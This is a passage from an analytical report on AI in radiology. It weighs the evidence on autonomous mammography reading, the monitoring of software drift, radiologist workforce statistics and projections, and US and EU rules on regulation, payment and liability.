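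Breast screening offers better data, because radiologists in Germany and Denmark also read the mammograms that AI tagged as normal. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. If the program had cleared all 154,891 tagged mammograms alone, it would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the group and avoided 1,885 needless recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

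This is the strongest observational evidence for partial autonomy, but the 20 cancers are probably an undercount. They include only cancers that a radiologist noticed, and radiologists who saw a normal tag may have looked less carefully. In the group read without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the program had rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. This gap is some evidence of automation bias, but the numbers are small and different radiologists read the two groups, so it may have another cause.

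In Denmark, the AI program Transpara had rated 53,438 mammograms as low risk by the end of 2022, 67% of the total. Radiologists found 14 cancers when they read them. According to Vejborg, all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which was available to the radiologists but not to Transpara. A program that compares successive mammograms might have detected some of them, and Vara's program already uses earlier images when they are available.

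Full autonomy looked much worse in a simulation that the Danish team ran on 114,421 older mammograms. An earlier version of Transpara, reading alone with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, raised 5,825 false alarms, while the radiologists raised 2,107. When the team let AI decide only the cases with the lowest and highest scores and left the rest to radiologists, there were 25% fewer false alarms than with radiologists alone, and sensitivity was 69.7% instead of 70.8%.

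### Drift and monitoring

An AI tool that is safe when a hospital installs it may not stay safe, because its accuracy can change as the hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients, a problem known as drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, where it was more sensitive than the first human reader. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the AI's threshold needed recalibrating.

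Developers change the software as well. During PRAIM, Vara released ten updates and replaced the AI models three times, so the published result is an average over several versions, possibly none of which is still in use. The Danish programme raised its low-risk threshold after six months, and the recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%.

As long as radiologists read every scan, a hospital can compare their reports with the AI's output and notice when the two start to diverge. The reason for a divergence can be ambiguous, as it was for the falling rejection rate in the lung-clot study. When AI reads scans autonomously, there is no radiologist's report to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has cleared.

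Having radiologists re-read a random sample of scans could work well for a common abnormality, but for breast cancer the sample would have to be enormous. If Danish radiologists had re-read a random 5% of the low-risk mammograms, they would have checked about 2,700 in 13 months and could have expected to find 0.7 cancers. The AI could have started missing twice as many without anyone noticing for years. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but only after women had fallen ill. Hospitals can get a quicker warning by tracking the share of scans that the software classifies as normal, which may shift soon after a change of scanner. A shift can show that something has changed, but not whether the AI is missing more cancers.

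## Surveys and labour statistics

Labour statistics are the most direct test of claim 4, that health systems need fewer radiologists, and so far they contradict it. The United States and the United Kingdom both have more radiologists than when Hinton spoke in Toronto, and professional bodies in both countries say there are too few. The figures are much less informative about how good the software is or how it has affected radiologists' work.

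### Jobs, pay and training in the United States

The longest data series come from a study by a team at Yale School of Medicine, which AuntMinnie summarises in *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports the growth in pay, and *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the growth in caseloads.

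| | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% | AuntMinnie |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | +4% | AuntMinnie |
| Doctors training in radiology | 4,584 (2010) | 5,630 (2024) | +23% | AuntMinnie |
| Training posts offered each year | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | +33% | AuntMinnie |
| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) | +48% | Mousa |
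| Caseloads | 2018 | early 2025 | +25% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Other counts of practising radiologists also show growth, though at different rates and over different years. The American College of Radiology's research institute found an increase of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that the number had grown by about 10% in the past ten years. Khosla expected radiologists, or at least some physicians, to become obsolete during this period.

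Ajay Malhotra, who led the Yale study, said of the increase in training that "almost none of that growth has reached patients". This is a little harsh, because the count of practising radiologists stops in 2022, before a doctor who began training in 2018 would have finished.

Mousa reports a record 1,208 training posts in 2025 "across all radiology specialties", but that figure seems to cover only diagnostic radiology. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) gives 1,210 diagnostic posts for that year, and 1,412 including interventional radiology. In March 2026 there were 1,241 diagnostic posts and a combined total of 1,478, which Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) describes as the most ever. Hospitals are evidently not following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, though the number of posts only partly reflects expectations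 of future demand, since trainees also do some of the hospital's work.

The medical website Medscape put radiologists' average pay at $571,000 for 2025, up 9% from a year earlier. That implies about $524,000 the year before, so the $520,000 figure also in circulation is probably from that year. Average pay has risen 48% since 2015 before adjusting for inflation, and considerably less after.

Job advertisements also suggest a shortage of radiologists. RadBoard, a recruiting platform, counted 7,469 advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one for every five radiologists in the country, which seems too many to be separate full-time vacancies, so some employers and agencies may be advertising the same job. Mousa writes that vacancy rates reached a record in 2025.

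A shortage can arise from radiologists leaving as well as from growing demand. According to the American College of Radiology, the share leaving each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% in 2019 and 2.5% in 2022. But AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* reports that researchers at NYU Langone Health found that radiologists leave at a lower rate than other health care providers, and concluded that departures are not the main cause. Both findings can be true, because the rate for radiologists can double and still be lower than the rate for other providers.

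### Shortage and hiring freezes in the United Kingdom

Every radiology department in the UK answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. At the end of 2025 the NHS had the equivalent of 4,513 full-time permanent radiologists, 808 more than five years earlier. The number of consultants, the senior grade, grew by an average of 3.9% a year over that period, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year. In the latest year, the number of consultants grew by 4.3% and the number of complex scans by 9%.

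The college estimates that the country needs 2,313 more consultants, 32% of the total required, to read scans safely within contracted hours. This shortfall can be much larger than the number of vacant posts. When an earlier census put it at 1,669, only a little over 200 vacancies had been open for a year or more, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology census reveals true scale of staff shortages in U.K*. The college also campaigns for more training posts, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

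In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze at some point, twice as many as in 2024, because their hospitals had run out of money. One radiologist who qualified that March told the college that employers kept cancelling posts and that it took until December to find a job. Hospitals were still short of radiologists, though the hiring figures alone might look like the first sign of replacement by AI. The same hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, about twice as much as in 2021 and enough to pay the salaries of 3,033 full-time consultants.

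The college's forecasts have not been very reliable either. Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe* reports a forecast shortfall of 44%, or 3,613 consultants, by 2025. The college has since changed its method, which makes the comparison with 32% uncertain. There is little reason to credit AI with the difference, since only about one in five departments said in the 2025 census that AI had reduced their workload. The college now forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030.

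### What employment says about AI's ability

The number of radiologists a health system needs depends on more than how well software reads:

radiologists needed = (scans × hours per scan + hours of other work) / hours each radiologist works

If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20% while the number of scans rises by 25%, total reading time stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and so does the number of jobs. With flat demand, employment would also stay the same if AI had no effect, or if excellent software went unused because the law required a doctor to read every scan.

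US caseloads have grown faster than the number of radiologists, so each radiologist probably reads more than before. AI, longer hours, quicker reading or better scanners may have contributed, but national totals don't show how much each did. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar hospitals with and without the software, and most of the studies described earlier found small or uncertain time savings.

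Employment figures can refute a forecast about jobs, such as the one attributed to Emanuel that computers might replace radiologists by 2020 or 2021, but not Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists on images. The figures also change slowly, because a hospital that decided today to train fewer radiologists would see the effect in its workforce only after 2030.

### Projections to 2055

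*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known projection of the US radiologist workforce. It starts with the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023, adds new entrants, estimated from training posts since 2005, and subtracts leavers, estimated from how long men and women stayed in practice between 2014 and 2023. If the number of training posts stayed at its 2024 level, there would be 47,119 radiologists in 2055, 25.7% more than in 2023. If posts kept growing, there would be 52,591, an increase of 40.3%.

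The model allows for less growth than the "at least 26%" that summaries sometimes give. If training posts were frozen and radiologists left at the higher rate seen since the pandemic, growth would be 20.9%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). All these rates are slower than recent growth. An increase of 25.7% over 32 years is about 0.7% a year, whereas the recent increase of 17.3% over nine years is about 1.8% a year.

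The supply model does not include AI. A companion study projects that the use of imaging will grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT by 2055, which is close to the projected growth in the number of radiologists. The researchers conclude from this that the shortage will persist. That follows only if a radiologist in 2055 can handle about as many scans as one can now, so the shortage forecast could be wrong even if the supply forecast is right.

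Radiologists objected to projections that shortages would persist into 2055. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, the Texas neuroradiologist Ben White called 30-year projections "a fool's errand" and doubted that AI would change nothing. Eric Christensen accepted the criticism as fair. He replied that the effect of AI is unknown, but that it is still useful to know how much depends on training posts and departures.

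In December 2025, federal forecasters projected that the supply of radiologists in 2038 would meet 90% of demand, slightly above the average for all physicians. The Association of American Medical Colleges did mention AI in its projection to 2034. It expected lower demand for radiologists and said AI could make them more productive, according to Radiology Business' *Physician shortage in radiology, other specialties could surpass 35,000 by 2034*.

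*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, posted by Langlotz and colleagues at Stanford in December 2025, is the most direct attempt to include AI in a forecast. It uses published studies to estimate how much time AI could save on each of a radiologist's tasks within five years. It concludes that AI could reduce the need for radiologists by up to 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%. Most of the saving would come from software that drafts reports and AI that clears some normal X-rays and mammograms on its own. Software that looks for unrelated disease on existing scans would add work, because radiologists would have to document what it finds.

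Even so, the team calls job losses "unlikely for the foreseeable future", Morton reports in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?*. The team expects growth in imaging to more than offset the saving, since the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, has nearly doubled in a decade. But even a full doubling in ten years means growth of about 41% in five, less than the 49% needed to cancel a saving of 33%. The table shows how total demand for radiologists' time would change, assuming that all their work grows in line with scans. The last column uses the slower growth in caseloads since 2018.

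| Time saved by AI | If scans grow 41% in five years | If scans grow 17% in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | +22% | +1% |
| 33% | −5% | −21% |
| 49% | −28% | −40% |

A fall of 5% would do little more than ease the present shortage, while a fall of 21% would probably reduce jobs or hours. Langlotz's optimism about employment therefore depends on AI saving less than his central estimate, or on imaging growing at least as fast as it has. He also assumes that hospitals will use AI to clear scans without a radiologist, which hardly any do.

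### How many radiologists use AI

Estimates of AI use range from a fifth to three quarters, largely because the surveys asked different people at different times. *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports a late 2018 survey of European Society of Radiology members, in which 20% of respondents were using AI and another 30% planned to. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In the UK census for 2025, 75% of departments used it.

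The British figure would be lower if it counted individual radiologists, because a department counts as a user even if only one of its radiologists ever opens the program. The European figure may overstate use at the time, since people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it. Only 2.8% of the 24,000 members completed the survey, and half of the respondents worked at teaching hospitals. The results also depend on what respondents count as AI, and the Royal College suspects that some departments overlook software built into their scanners.

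The European radiologists surveyed were split on how AI would affect their work. About 32% expected more jobs within five to ten years, 23% expected fewer, and the rest expected no effect. Similar shares expected the amount of reporting to fall (38%) and to rise (37%).

In the British census, heads of department reported what had happened. The workload percentages cover only departments that use the relevant type of tool.

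| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Prioritising scans | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Scheduling staff | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The 2016 forecasts centred on tools that interpret images, and these were slightly more likely to add work than to remove it. One radiologist told the college that AI slows down reports on acute stroke because it is often wrong, and radiologists then have to explain why in the report. Faster scanners also add work by producing more images to read.

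The college concludes that report drafting has the most unexploited potential. This may be right, and it agrees with the Stanford forecast, but the evidence in the census is thin. The census covers roughly 160 departments, so about 18 use such tools and only four or so noticed a saving. (Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, says its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of their reports, but he is selling it.)

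These are managers' impressions rather than measurements, and some of the tools had been running for only a few months. Still, when the census asked about measures to raise productivity, 28% of the departments that had introduced AI said it had worked, compared with 70% of those that had hired more support staff or redistributed tasks. In a 2025 American survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of those trying or using AI in radiology reported a "high" degree of success. Success in that survey could mean better diagnosis as well as time saved, so the two results are not directly comparable.

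AI can greatly reduce one kind of reading and still barely affect staffing. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that Norway's 16 breast centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024, of which reading screening mammograms took up 6.5, or 9%. If AI cut the readings by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, and reading time fell in proportion, it would free about three positions nationwide.

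### Burnout among Chinese radiologists

AI may make radiologists' work worse. In a 2024 survey of 6,726 radiologists in China, burnout was 20% more common among those who used AI, according to Wachter. That difference is relative, not 20 percentage points. Studies of this kind often compare odds rather than rates, which would make the gap even smaller. For example, if 40% of radiologists who didn't use AI were burnt out, 20% higher odds would mean that about 44% of those who used it were.

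AI could plausibly cause burnout by flagging more things to check, or by taking away the easy scans and leaving radiologists with the difficult ones. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, adds that reading many normal scans refreshes radiologists' sense of what normal looks like, and that they would lose this benefit if software cleared those scans first.

But the survey can't show that AI caused the burnout. Wachter points out that radiologists who were already burnt out may have been the ones who chose to use AI. Heavy workloads could also explain the link, since the review describes them as a consistent risk factor for burnout and the busiest hospitals have the most reason to buy AI. Researchers can adjust for workload, but only as well as they can measure it. Following the same radiologists from before their hospitals introduced AI would give better evidence.

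### Whether the predictions put students off

Hinton's forecast could have worsened a shortage of radiologists by discouraging students from choosing the field, and Wachter thinks this happened in the United States. He writes that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training posts in 2020, because students thought the career was too risky, and that the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024.

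The single figure of 41% cannot show a fall, and Wachter gives no figure for the years before October 2016. If the share was already low in 2015, Hinton's prediction did not cause it. A poor job market for new radiologists, for example, would also have put students off.

The share also depends heavily on who counts as a US graduate. American medical schools award the MD and the DO (doctor of osteopathic medicine), and both degrees qualify a doctor to train in radiology. Residency Programs List's *Radiology-diagnostic Residency* breaks down the diagnostic posts that doctors enter straight from medical school, about an eighth of the total. In 2026 MDs filled 55% of these posts, and MDs and DOs together filled 78%. A figure of 41% that left out DOs, or covered only this small group of posts, would be weak evidence of how students in general saw radiology.

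If Wachter's figures are right and comparable, however, students returned to radiology between 2020 and 2024, while AI was improving quickly, so any deterrent effect lasted only a few years. They may have stopped believing the forecasts, or noticed the pay and the job advertisements.

Auloge, Garnon and colleagues (2020) report in *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* that radiology fell from the most attractive specialty among students in France in 2012 to the seventh in 2017. They link the decline to the promotion of AI. The timing makes this doubtful, because about four of those five years had passed before Hinton, Obermeyer and Emanuel made their predictions. Rankings for the years in between would show whether the fall came suddenly in 2017 or began earlier.

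Auloge and colleagues also surveyed students at two French medical schools and one Belgian one in 2019. Of the 1,459 who replied, 35% thought AI was a threat to radiologists, but 91% thought radiology had a future. At least a quarter of respondents must have held both views, and they may have expected AI to change the job or reduce the number of posts without abolishing it. The response rate was 15%, and the survey had no question about whether AI had changed anyone's choice of career. Auloge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 83% of medical students disagreed that AI would replace radiologists.

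British records give the clearest evidence against a lasting effect. Doctors have filled at least 99% of first-year radiology training posts every year since 2013. Competition rose from about four applications per post in 2013 to 11 in 2025, though some of that increase may come from doctors applying to more specialties at once, and the two figures would not show a brief dip around 2017. Even so, far more doctors wanted to train in radiology than there were posts available.

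The latest American figures are weaker. In March 2026 programmes offered more posts than ever to a smaller pool of applicants. They filled 148 of the 156 diagnostic posts open to new graduates, or 95%, compared with 97% in 2025. Doctors from foreign medical schools took 27 of these posts, up from 16. AuntMinnie (2026) reports that interventional radiology programmes filled 66 of their 70 posts for new graduates. Mitchell Katz's remarks about replacing radiologists cannot explain the weaker figures, because he made them five days after the results came out. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Fortune she worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists may discourage medical students. If it did so in 2026, hospitals will notice the effect from about 2031, when that year's recruits finish their training.

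## Law, payment and liability

Katz's proposal depended on a change in the rules. Under US rules on medical devices, mammography, payment and malpractice, reading the scan is a doctor's job, so a hospital that wanted AI to read alone would have to deal with all four. In the European Union, companies can already sell software that reports some images without a doctor, so the EU offers a partial test of whether US rules are keeping capable tools out of use.

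### Intended use

The FDA judges a device by its intended use, which is the purpose for which the maker sells it, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. Three companies could sell the same nodule-finding program, one to mark nodules for a radiologist, another to move suspicious scans up the queue and a third to clear scans that have no nodules. In law these would be three different devices, and each would need its own evidence.

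Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which requires the two to have the same intended use. A program meant to read scans without a radiologist therefore can't qualify by comparison with one that advises a radiologist. Its maker would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new device category.

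The existing categories carry the following conditions, taken from federal regulations reproduced by AGORA (*21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*), eCFR (*§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*) and, for triage, FindLaw.

| Category | What the software may do | What the maker has to show | What stays with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
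| Detection | Mark places that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it | Full review of the images, triage and diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | Describe how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Readers perform better with it | Decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
| Triage | Alert clinicians to an urgent scan | It prioritises effectively, for example by getting urgent scans reviewed sooner | Finding the abnormality, and reading every scan in the queue |

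Katz's plan would not fit these categories even if the software were more accurate. The test for detection and diagnosis software compares how readers perform with and without it, so it can't be applied to a program that works without a reader. Triage software has to leave every scan in the queue, but Katz wants to remove the normal ones.

An FDA device category applies from the day the agency authorises the first product of its kind, which can be years before it publishes the rule. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) formalised a category for combined detection and diagnosis software that had applied since May 2018. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026), the June 2026 rule on measurement software,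 formalised a decision of February 2023.

Federal device law restricts companies more than doctors. A doctor may use a cleared device for a purpose its maker does not claim, so the law would not by itself stop a hospital from letting detection software decide which chest X-rays are normal. State law could prevent this. New York, for example, counts diagnosing disease as practising medicine and allows only licensed people to do it.

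### Clearance finding by finding

By 4 September 2026, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). At the end of March it had 1,524, including 1,164 for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. These totals overstate how much image reading AI can do. The companies with the most entries are GE HealthCare (130), Siemens Healthineers (95) and Philips (58), which all make scanners, so many of the entries are probably programs that sharpen images or speed up scanning. A new version of an old product can also get its own entry.

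Companies that make image-reading software have usually sought clearance for one or a few findings at a time. Each finding needs a test set with enough positive cases, from enough kinds of patients and scanners, and a reliable reference answer for each case. If a finding appears in one in 1,000 chest X-rays, collecting 100 examples means searching about 100,000.

Harrison.ai, which makes one of the report-drafting tools described earlier, tried to change this. In October 2025 it petitioned the FDA to let companies with one clearance for detection, diagnosis or triage software sell further products of these types without a new 510(k) review. In return, the companies would monitor their products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their staff. Harrison.ai writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray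 for more than 100 findings. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey summarises its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A single clearance doesn't show that a company will test later products properly, because the expertise, data and reference answers it needs for one finding may be of little use for the next. The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether the mark is correct until the woman has had a biopsy.

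According to the refusal, the FDA had put every application under one of the product codes on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA takes this as evidence that experienced companies still submit poor tests, while Harrison.ai takes it as evidence that the standard is unreasonable. Knowing how many of the products improved during the delay would help decide between these interpretations.

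Most of the public comments opposed the petition. RSNA objected that granting it would let entirely new products, not just modified ones, into clinics without review. The American College of Radiology was more open to compromise in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026). It suggested that if only doctors qualified to interpret images unaided could use the software, the FDA might judge the software's own accuracy instead of requiring proof that it improves doctors' readings. That would make testing much cheaper, but it would remove the main pre-sale check on how doctors respond to the software. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, qualified radiologists gained nothing on average from an accurate program.

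In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA proposed dropping 510(k) review for radiology AI. The Biden administration abandoned the plan after radiology groups objected, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

### Broader products in 2026

Several products with wide coverage have still reached the US market through the existing categories. In January 2026 the FDA cleared an Aidoc system that checks body CT scans for 14 urgent conditions, 11 of them new, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. RegDataLab's *510(k) K252970* lists it as triage software, so it can raise an alert but may not mark where the problem is. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports that Qure.ai's chest X-ray detector covers six regions, including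 the lungs, heart and bones. Its clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker release updates it has described in advance without another application. The FDA suggested such plans to Harrison.ai as an alternative to an exemption.

Checking for more conditions makes false alarms harder to control. Aidoc reports an average specificity of 98% for the 11 new conditions. If false alarms for different conditions were independent, about 20% of scans with none of the 11 would set off at least one alert (1 − 0.98¹¹). The true share is probably lower, because a confusing scan is likely to trigger several false alarms at once. But a company that adds conditions has to raise the specificity for each one to keep the total number of false alarms tolerable.

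Report-drafting software has the same problem on a larger scale, since a draft could mention any of thousands of findings. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), Louis Blankemeier, the head of the start-up Cognita, says of testing them individually, "We can't do every one." A draft can also be wrong about where a finding is, how severe it is or whether it has changed. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and sometimes invent things.

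None of these drafting tools had FDA authorisation in June 2026, though some radiology practices were using them in approved research studies. In a pilot study that Harrison.ai cites in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, showing readers a draft cut reporting time by 49%. If that held up in ordinary practice, hospitals could need far fewer hours of radiologists' work, even with a radiologist still legally responsible for every report.

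The FDA has relaxed its policy on some software that does not analyse images. According to a news report quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), products that give a doctor a single recommendation can now skip review if they meet the agency's other conditions. This might cover a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings, but federal law still requires FDA review for programs that analyse the scan itself.

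### Mammography law and Medicare

Breast screening, Katz's main example, is subject to the strictest US law. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a qualified physician has to interpret every mammogram. The FDA's regulations require that physician to have a medical licence and specific training, to read 240 mammograms under supervision initially, and to read at least 960 every two years after that. The report has to name the physician. A screening centre therefore couldn't let AI issue results alone, even if the FDA cleared a program to do so. But the law sets no minimum time for each mammogram, so it would allow physicians to read much faster with software.

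Medicare divides the price of a scan into a technical part, which covers the machine, staff and supplies, and a professional part, which covers the interpretation and written report. It pays the professional part only when a physician personally does that work for that patient.

A practice paid by the scan has good reason to buy AI that speeds up its radiologists but none to buy AI that replaces them, because it earns no professional fee when a program reads alone. In a hypothetical example, a practice earns $30 for interpreting a scan and spends $20 on the radiologist's time, leaving $10. A $3 AI program that halves the radiologist's time would raise that to $17. If the program read the scan alone, the practice would lose $3.

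The incentive is different for organisations with fixed budgets, such as NHS hospitals. Brunner, the Los Angeles radiology director who answered Katz, said his department's revenue is largely fixed, so it can save money only by cutting costs (AuntMinnie). A department like his would lose little income if software read images without a radiologist.

Medicare has sometimes paid extra for the software itself. It once added $7 to the fee for a screening mammogram read with computer-aided detection. Mousa writes that it stopped in 2018, by which time large studies had found no benefit. For hospital inpatients, Medicare normally pays a fixed sum per stay, so the hospital bears the cost of any AI. Medicare makes temporary add-on payments for some new technology, on top of what it pays the radiologist. According to AuntMinnie, these payments cover Aidoc's CT triage system for three years from October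 2026.

The American College of Radiology told the FDA that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating AI software or monitoring it after installation, and that small practices often can't afford to do either. It also warned that exempting products from FDA clearance could make them harder to bill for, because the standard billing codes require clearance where the law requires it.

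### Autonomous reading in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, makers of higher-risk medical software apply for certification from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. Oxipit received its certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays in 2022 (*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*).

Breast screening followed on 2 September 2026, when Vara (2026) announced the first certification of software to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening only, not women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal. A monitoring system tracks changes in equipment, recall rates and the number of cancers found, and returns a site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Even so, as the Danish figures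 showed, a rise in missed cancers among the women the software had cleared could go unnoticed for years.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* criticises the evidence behind the certificate. Vara relies largely on PRAIM, a German study that did not test letting the software clear mammograms alone, because radiologists read every one. The criticism is fair, although PRAIM does show how few cancers radiologists found among the mammograms the software had tagged as normal.

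A European certificate allows a company to sell the software but does not require any screening programme to use it. National guidelines govern how programmes read mammograms, and some rule out autonomous triage. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of medical AI, but lawmakers have postponed that requirement until August 2028.

Britain is more restrictive in practice, because a human still has to sign each report. That person does not have to be a doctor, since specially trained radiographers (the British term for technologists) already report many X-rays in the NHS. Hospitals could therefore rely less on radiologists by having radiographers check the software's reports.

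### Who is liable

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor was less careful than a competent doctor would have been, and that this caused the harm. A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI result faces much the same liability as one who misreads the scan unaided, because under the terms of the software's clearance the doctor still makes the decision. The patient may also sue the software's maker over a defective product. Under the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in Medtronic v. Lohr, 510(k) clearance generally does not block such a claim, but the maker can argue that the radiologist should have caught the mistake.

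Radiologists who overrule AI software may be more likely to be found liable if the software was right. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found it, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

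These percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts because the participants read a short description at home, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors. The difference between the percentages still gives radiologists a reason to go along with an alert they believe is false. At the remote-reading company described earlier, almost four in five alerts for brain bleeding were false. Radiologists there have to overrule most of these alerts, and if one they overruled turns out to be right, a lawyer could use the record of it against them.

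If no doctor looked at the scan, the claim falls on the hospital, the AI's maker or both. Mousa quotes wording now common in malpractice insurance that limits cover to "interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". She also mentions an "Absolute AI Exclusion" from the insurer Berkley. That example is weaker because Berkley seems to have written it mainly for policies covering company directors and general professional liability, not for hospitals.

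Insurers worry that one fault in a program can harm many patients. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year and misses one extra cancer per 10,000 mammograms harms one more woman every two years. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If a program read that many on its own and missed extra cancers at the same rate, it would miss 25 more a month until someone noticed.

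The maker of an AI program can take on liability for its errors. Since 2018, the FDA has allowed IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, to work without a doctor. According to Mousa, its maker carries liability insurance and compensates clinics for damages caused by the program's errors, if the clinics follow the label exactly. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the program must reject photographs that are too poor to judge. A similar contract for mammograms would cost more, because a missed cancer can lead to a very large claim, but the cost would fall if the program proved reliable.

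A revised EU directive on product liability expressly includes software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

### The dispute over Katz's proposal

Katz and the hospital chiefs who agreed with him treated the law as the main obstacle. Harrison.ai makes a similar case against the FDA, estimating that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Both have a financial interest in the argument, since Harrison.ai has products waiting to enter the US market and Katz could save on radiologists' salaries.

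Most of the radiologists who replied said that the software was not good enough. Brunner listed hallucinations and missing infrastructure as well as regulation. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School told Hall (2026) that AI makes critical errors. He compared radiology with aviation, where aircraft can largely fly themselves but still carry two pilots, and said he would choose the plane with pilots whatever the data showed. This explains why patients might want a radiologist, but we would need the data to tell whether the radiologist makes them safer.

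Katz's argument is reasonable for clearly normal mammograms. Radiologists in Denmark found very few cancers among the mammograms the software had rated low risk, and radiologists miss some cancers too. Mohammed Suhail's prediction that any reading by AI alone would immediately kill patients is therefore too strong. But American screening differs enough from the Danish and German programmes that US hospitals would need results from their own patients before relying on the European figures.

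For most other scans, the radiologists have the better argument. No company has shown in routine care that its software can report an examination as open-ended as an abdominal CT without a radiologist. The drafting models that come closest still give the wrong location for some findings and invent others, and repealing the rules would not correct these errors.

Europe's experience also suggests that rules are not the only obstacle to autonomous reading. Oxipit has had its certificate since 2022, yet there is still little evidence of autonomous reading in routine use. However, national guidelines and signature requirements remained in force in many places, so this is an imperfect test.

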